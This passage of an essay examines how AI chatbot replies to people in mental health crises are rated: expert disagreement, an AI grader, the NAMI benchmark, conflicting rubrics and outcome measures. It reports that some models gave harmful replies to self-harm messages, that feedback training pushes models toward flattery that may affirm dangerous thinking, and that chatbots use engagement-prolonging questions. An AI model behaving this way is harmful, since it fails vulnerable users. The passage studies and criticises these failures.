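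Four experts, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health practice and lived experience, sorted 206 of the messages by hand. Any two of them chose the same category only about two-thirds of the time. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so the researchers used it to sort the rest.

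The same model then graded 30,660 replies from five models, including its own. Two human raters had checked its marks on a sample. The model's marks were within one point of a human's 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. One human gave a higher mark than the other in 33% of cases and a lower one in 7%, so a model's score would have depended somewhat on which of them graded its replies.

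Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies got the lowest mark, for harmful content. These figures are low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Grok 4 Fast, the worst model on messages about self-harm, gave harmful replies to 17.5% of them. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.55 out of 5 across all messages but 3.67 on those about suicidal thoughts. Many of its replies apologised, said it couldn't provide the help the user needed, and suggested a professional. The grader typically gave these replies a 3, meaning they were only partly appropriate.

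All five models are now old, and each received only one message with no history. The paper also doesn't identify which raters had lived experience, so it can't show whether those raters judged replies differently from the psychologists. That would have been one of the most useful findings from such a mixed team.

### NAMI's benchmark

The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI) is giving people with lived experience a larger role in evaluating AI responses. NAMI's *FAQ* (2025) describes its work with John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. People with lived experience, family members, volunteers and local leaders are to help write the test scenarios, decide what "safe and supportive" means, and review the AI's replies. The first phases cover crisis response, accuracy, and whether replies respect people's cultures and identities. NAMI (2026)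 has since expanded the partnership.

People with lived experience could contribute as much by helping to write the scenarios as by rating replies. A professional might never think of writing a simulated user who hides her distress by saying thank you, like the hotline caller in Mead and Hilton's paper. Someone who has made such a call could write that user, along with a rubric for checking whether the assistant notices her distress.

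The FAQ doesn't explain what happens when reviewers with lived experience and clinicians disagree about a reply. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *MindBench.ai*, the page for the project's testing platform, argues that no single perspective is enough to decide whether these tools are safe and effective, but a benchmark still has to turn several perspectives into a published result.

### Twelve peer supporters and six professionals

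*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* gives an example of such a disagreement. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with a client who was played by a version of GPT-4o and worried about school, friends and the future. Software suggested replies, which nine of the supporters used. Six mental health professionals (four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each watched recordings of two chats.

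The professionals liked much of the paraphrasing and reassurance, but thought supporters often gave advice before understanding the problem and assumed feelings the client had not expressed. They were most concerned when supporters missed signs of danger, such as the client telling one supporter about wanting to "escape from all these". Another supporter tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow, and wrote so mechanically that the reviewer wondered whether the supporter was human.

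Perhaps the supporters needed better training. They had meant to avoid giving advice, and one described trying to make the client feel that they were in it together, but the professional who reviewed that chat thought it resembled coaching. If supporters fall short of their own aims, different standards can't be the whole explanation.

But the two groups judged some things differently. Some professionals criticised supporters for talking about themselves or checking in about practical matters, though both can build solidarity between peers. According to the paper, professional training, much of it Western, values putting feelings into words. Many people in Singapore value restraint and express distress indirectly, so brief practical advice may come across as care there.

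Each explanation fits some of the criticisms. Giving advice early is a fault by peer support's own standards, and so is failing to ask what someone means by wanting to escape. The objections to self-disclosure look more like a difference in standards. The study can't do much more to separate these explanations, because only one professional reviewed each chat, so an apparent disagreement between professions could just be between two people. Peer supporters in Singapore don't always need lived experience, so some of the 12 may not have been peers in Mead's sense. The client was also an AI, so no person in distress could be asked about the responses. It thanked people readily, and one reviewer thought its mood improved implausibly fast.

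People who have been in distress could help by rating the same 12 transcripts without seeing the professionals' comments. The case for training would be stronger if they also disliked the early advice, but the rubric would need to change if they valued the self-disclosure that professionals marked down.

### One reply on two rubrics

In the earlier example, a woman was offered 988 and refused it because a previous call had brought police to her door. She also said she wasn't planning anything that night. The assistant replied, "That sounds frightening. I won't keep repeating the number. Was it only the police, or did the call itself make things worse?"

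| Rubric | Criterion | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Names a crisis service | 0 |
| Referral | Encourages her to contact a service or professional | 0 |
| Consent and choice | Accepts her refusal without pressure | 1 |
| Consent and choice | Offers her a choice about what to do next | 0 |
| Consent and choice | Shows willingness to keep talking | 1 |

The reply scores zero out of two for referral and two out of three for consent and choice. It loses the third point because it asks a question but gives her no options, though a more generous rater might give credit for the question. A company that used only the referral rubric would train its model to repeat the phone number. Press coverage can encourage the view that help means referral, as Nix's headline in TIME did.

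The consent rubric can also go wrong, and more dangerously. Later in the conversation, the woman writes that she is going to end her life now. A reply that accepted her refusal, asked whether she would rather talk or sit quietly, and promised to stay would score three out of three even though she could die.

The two rubrics conflict less if raters score the whole conversation and the criteria depend on how much danger the person is in, as in the clause about refused helplines. The reply about the police would then pass, because the assistant had already given her the number in its previous message. People who have refused helplines, and people who are glad that someone kept offering, could help decide what counts as a rise in danger.

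"Willingness to keep talking" also needs a careful definition, because a company can profit from it. Common Sense Media, an American child safety nonprofit, assessed four leading chatbots in 2025 and, as Saltz and Leibowicz report, criticised follow-up questions that keep teenagers in the chat when they need a person. The therapists in Judd's study would have given credit for similar questions. A good criterion would depend on the question's purpose. The question about the police helps the assistant find another route to support, whereas repeatedly saying "tell me more" may only prolong the chat.

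### What an average can hide

Suppose ten people rate two replies to the same woman from 1 to 5. Five are crisis clinicians, and five have had a police visit they didn't want. Reply A is the one about the police. Reply B is blander: "I'm sorry that happened. Support is there whenever you want it." **All of these ratings are invented.**

| | Clinicians | People who had an unwanted police visit | Average of all ten |
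|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 (average 2.0) | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 (average 4.8) | 3.4 |
| Reply B | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 (average 3.4) | 4, 3, 3, 3, 4 (average 3.4) | 3.4 |

A leaderboard would show a tie, even though Reply A is close to ideal for the second group and worries the clinicians, while nobody minds Reply B much. The average also depends on how many raters come from each group. With eight clinicians and two people from the second group, each rating at their group's average, Reply A's average would fall to about 2.6.

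Combining everyone with lived experience into one group could hide another disagreement, because people who are grateful that somebody overruled them might agree with the clinicians about Reply A. Testers should therefore publish each group's ratings and reasons, and compare the AI grader's ratings with each group's. A grader that matches the average of all ten raters would score the replies equally, so training a model on those scores would favor neither reply.

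NAMI plans to let people compare tools on one aspect at a time, such as the accuracy of their information about crisis lines, and decide which aspects matter most. This partly addresses the problem that people have different priorities. A person who fears the police and a parent choosing an app for a teenager could reasonably pick different tools from the same results.

### What would show that a reply helped

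Even perfect agreement among raters would show only that they liked a reply. To measure whether the reply helped, researchers have to ask its recipients more than once.

| Outcome | How to find out | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person felt heard | Ask the next day what the assistant understood and what it missed | People may feel heard by an assistant that agrees with everything |
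| They disclosed again | Ask after a month whether they have told anyone else, and whether they would | Someone may confide only in the assistant |
| They reached someone | Ask whether they spoke to a person, and how it went | Opening a list of helplines is not a conversation |
| They were safe later | Ask about suicide attempts, injuries and unwanted police or hospital contact, and check death records with consent | Those who are worst off are the least likely to answer |

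The delay matters because the woman who called the hotline would probably have given a good rating as she hung up and a bad one an hour later. The last row includes unwanted police and hospital contact because a company that counted only missed emergencies would always have a reason to intervene more. People with lived experience could add outcomes that researchers overlook, such as whether somebody has since started hiding things from their therapist.

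Companies already collect thumbs-up ratings, which are faster to gather but reward flattery. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that training on human feedback favours agreeable replies, and that an agreeable model may affirm dangerous thinking. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are consistent with this. Whether people feel heard is worth measuring, but a company shouldn't train a model on it unless later outcomes also improve.

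### Why these outcomes are hard to measure

Suicide is rare even among people at high risk. At the death rate Robert Litman estimated for this group, a standard calculation suggests that a trial of a new way of responding would need to follow about 12,000 people for two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in deaths. Suicide attempts are more common, so researchers could detect a one-quarter reduction in attempts by following about 2,200 people for six months, assuming the rate in the comparison group of the Michigan peer support trial. A large AI company has enough users for either trial, but many participants would probably drop out, as they did in Michigan.

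Researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to receive one of two responses that both seem acceptable, such as asking what puts them off a helpline or explaining what happens on the call. It would be unethical to give half the participants a reply that the researchers expected to be worse. People who agree to take part would probably trust the company more than average, so the study would miss those who fear being watched.

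To follow up with people, researchers also need to know who they are. Many people choose a chatbot because it seems private, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that these conversations lack the legal protection that medical records have in the United States. A message asking "are you safe now?" could appear on a phone that a violent partner is holding, so researchers would need to ask beforehand how and when to make contact. Participants at the workshop suggested that a trusted third party, rather than any one company, could hold sensitive conversations and give researchers access. The third party would still need users' consent, and a leak from it could expose users of several companies' chatbots at once.

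Reading replies to suicidal people for hours can be distressing, especially for someone who recognises their own words. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues let their raters pause or stop at any time. Those raters were also co-authors, which gave them more control over the work than outsiders paid per reply, who would lose money by stopping. Short sessions, paid breaks and being able to skip a conversation without giving a reason would help. But if the people closest to a situation tend to skip it, the remaining ratings come from people it affects less. Testers should therefore record which conversations raters skip, and ask whether anyone who skipped one would rather discuss it than score it.
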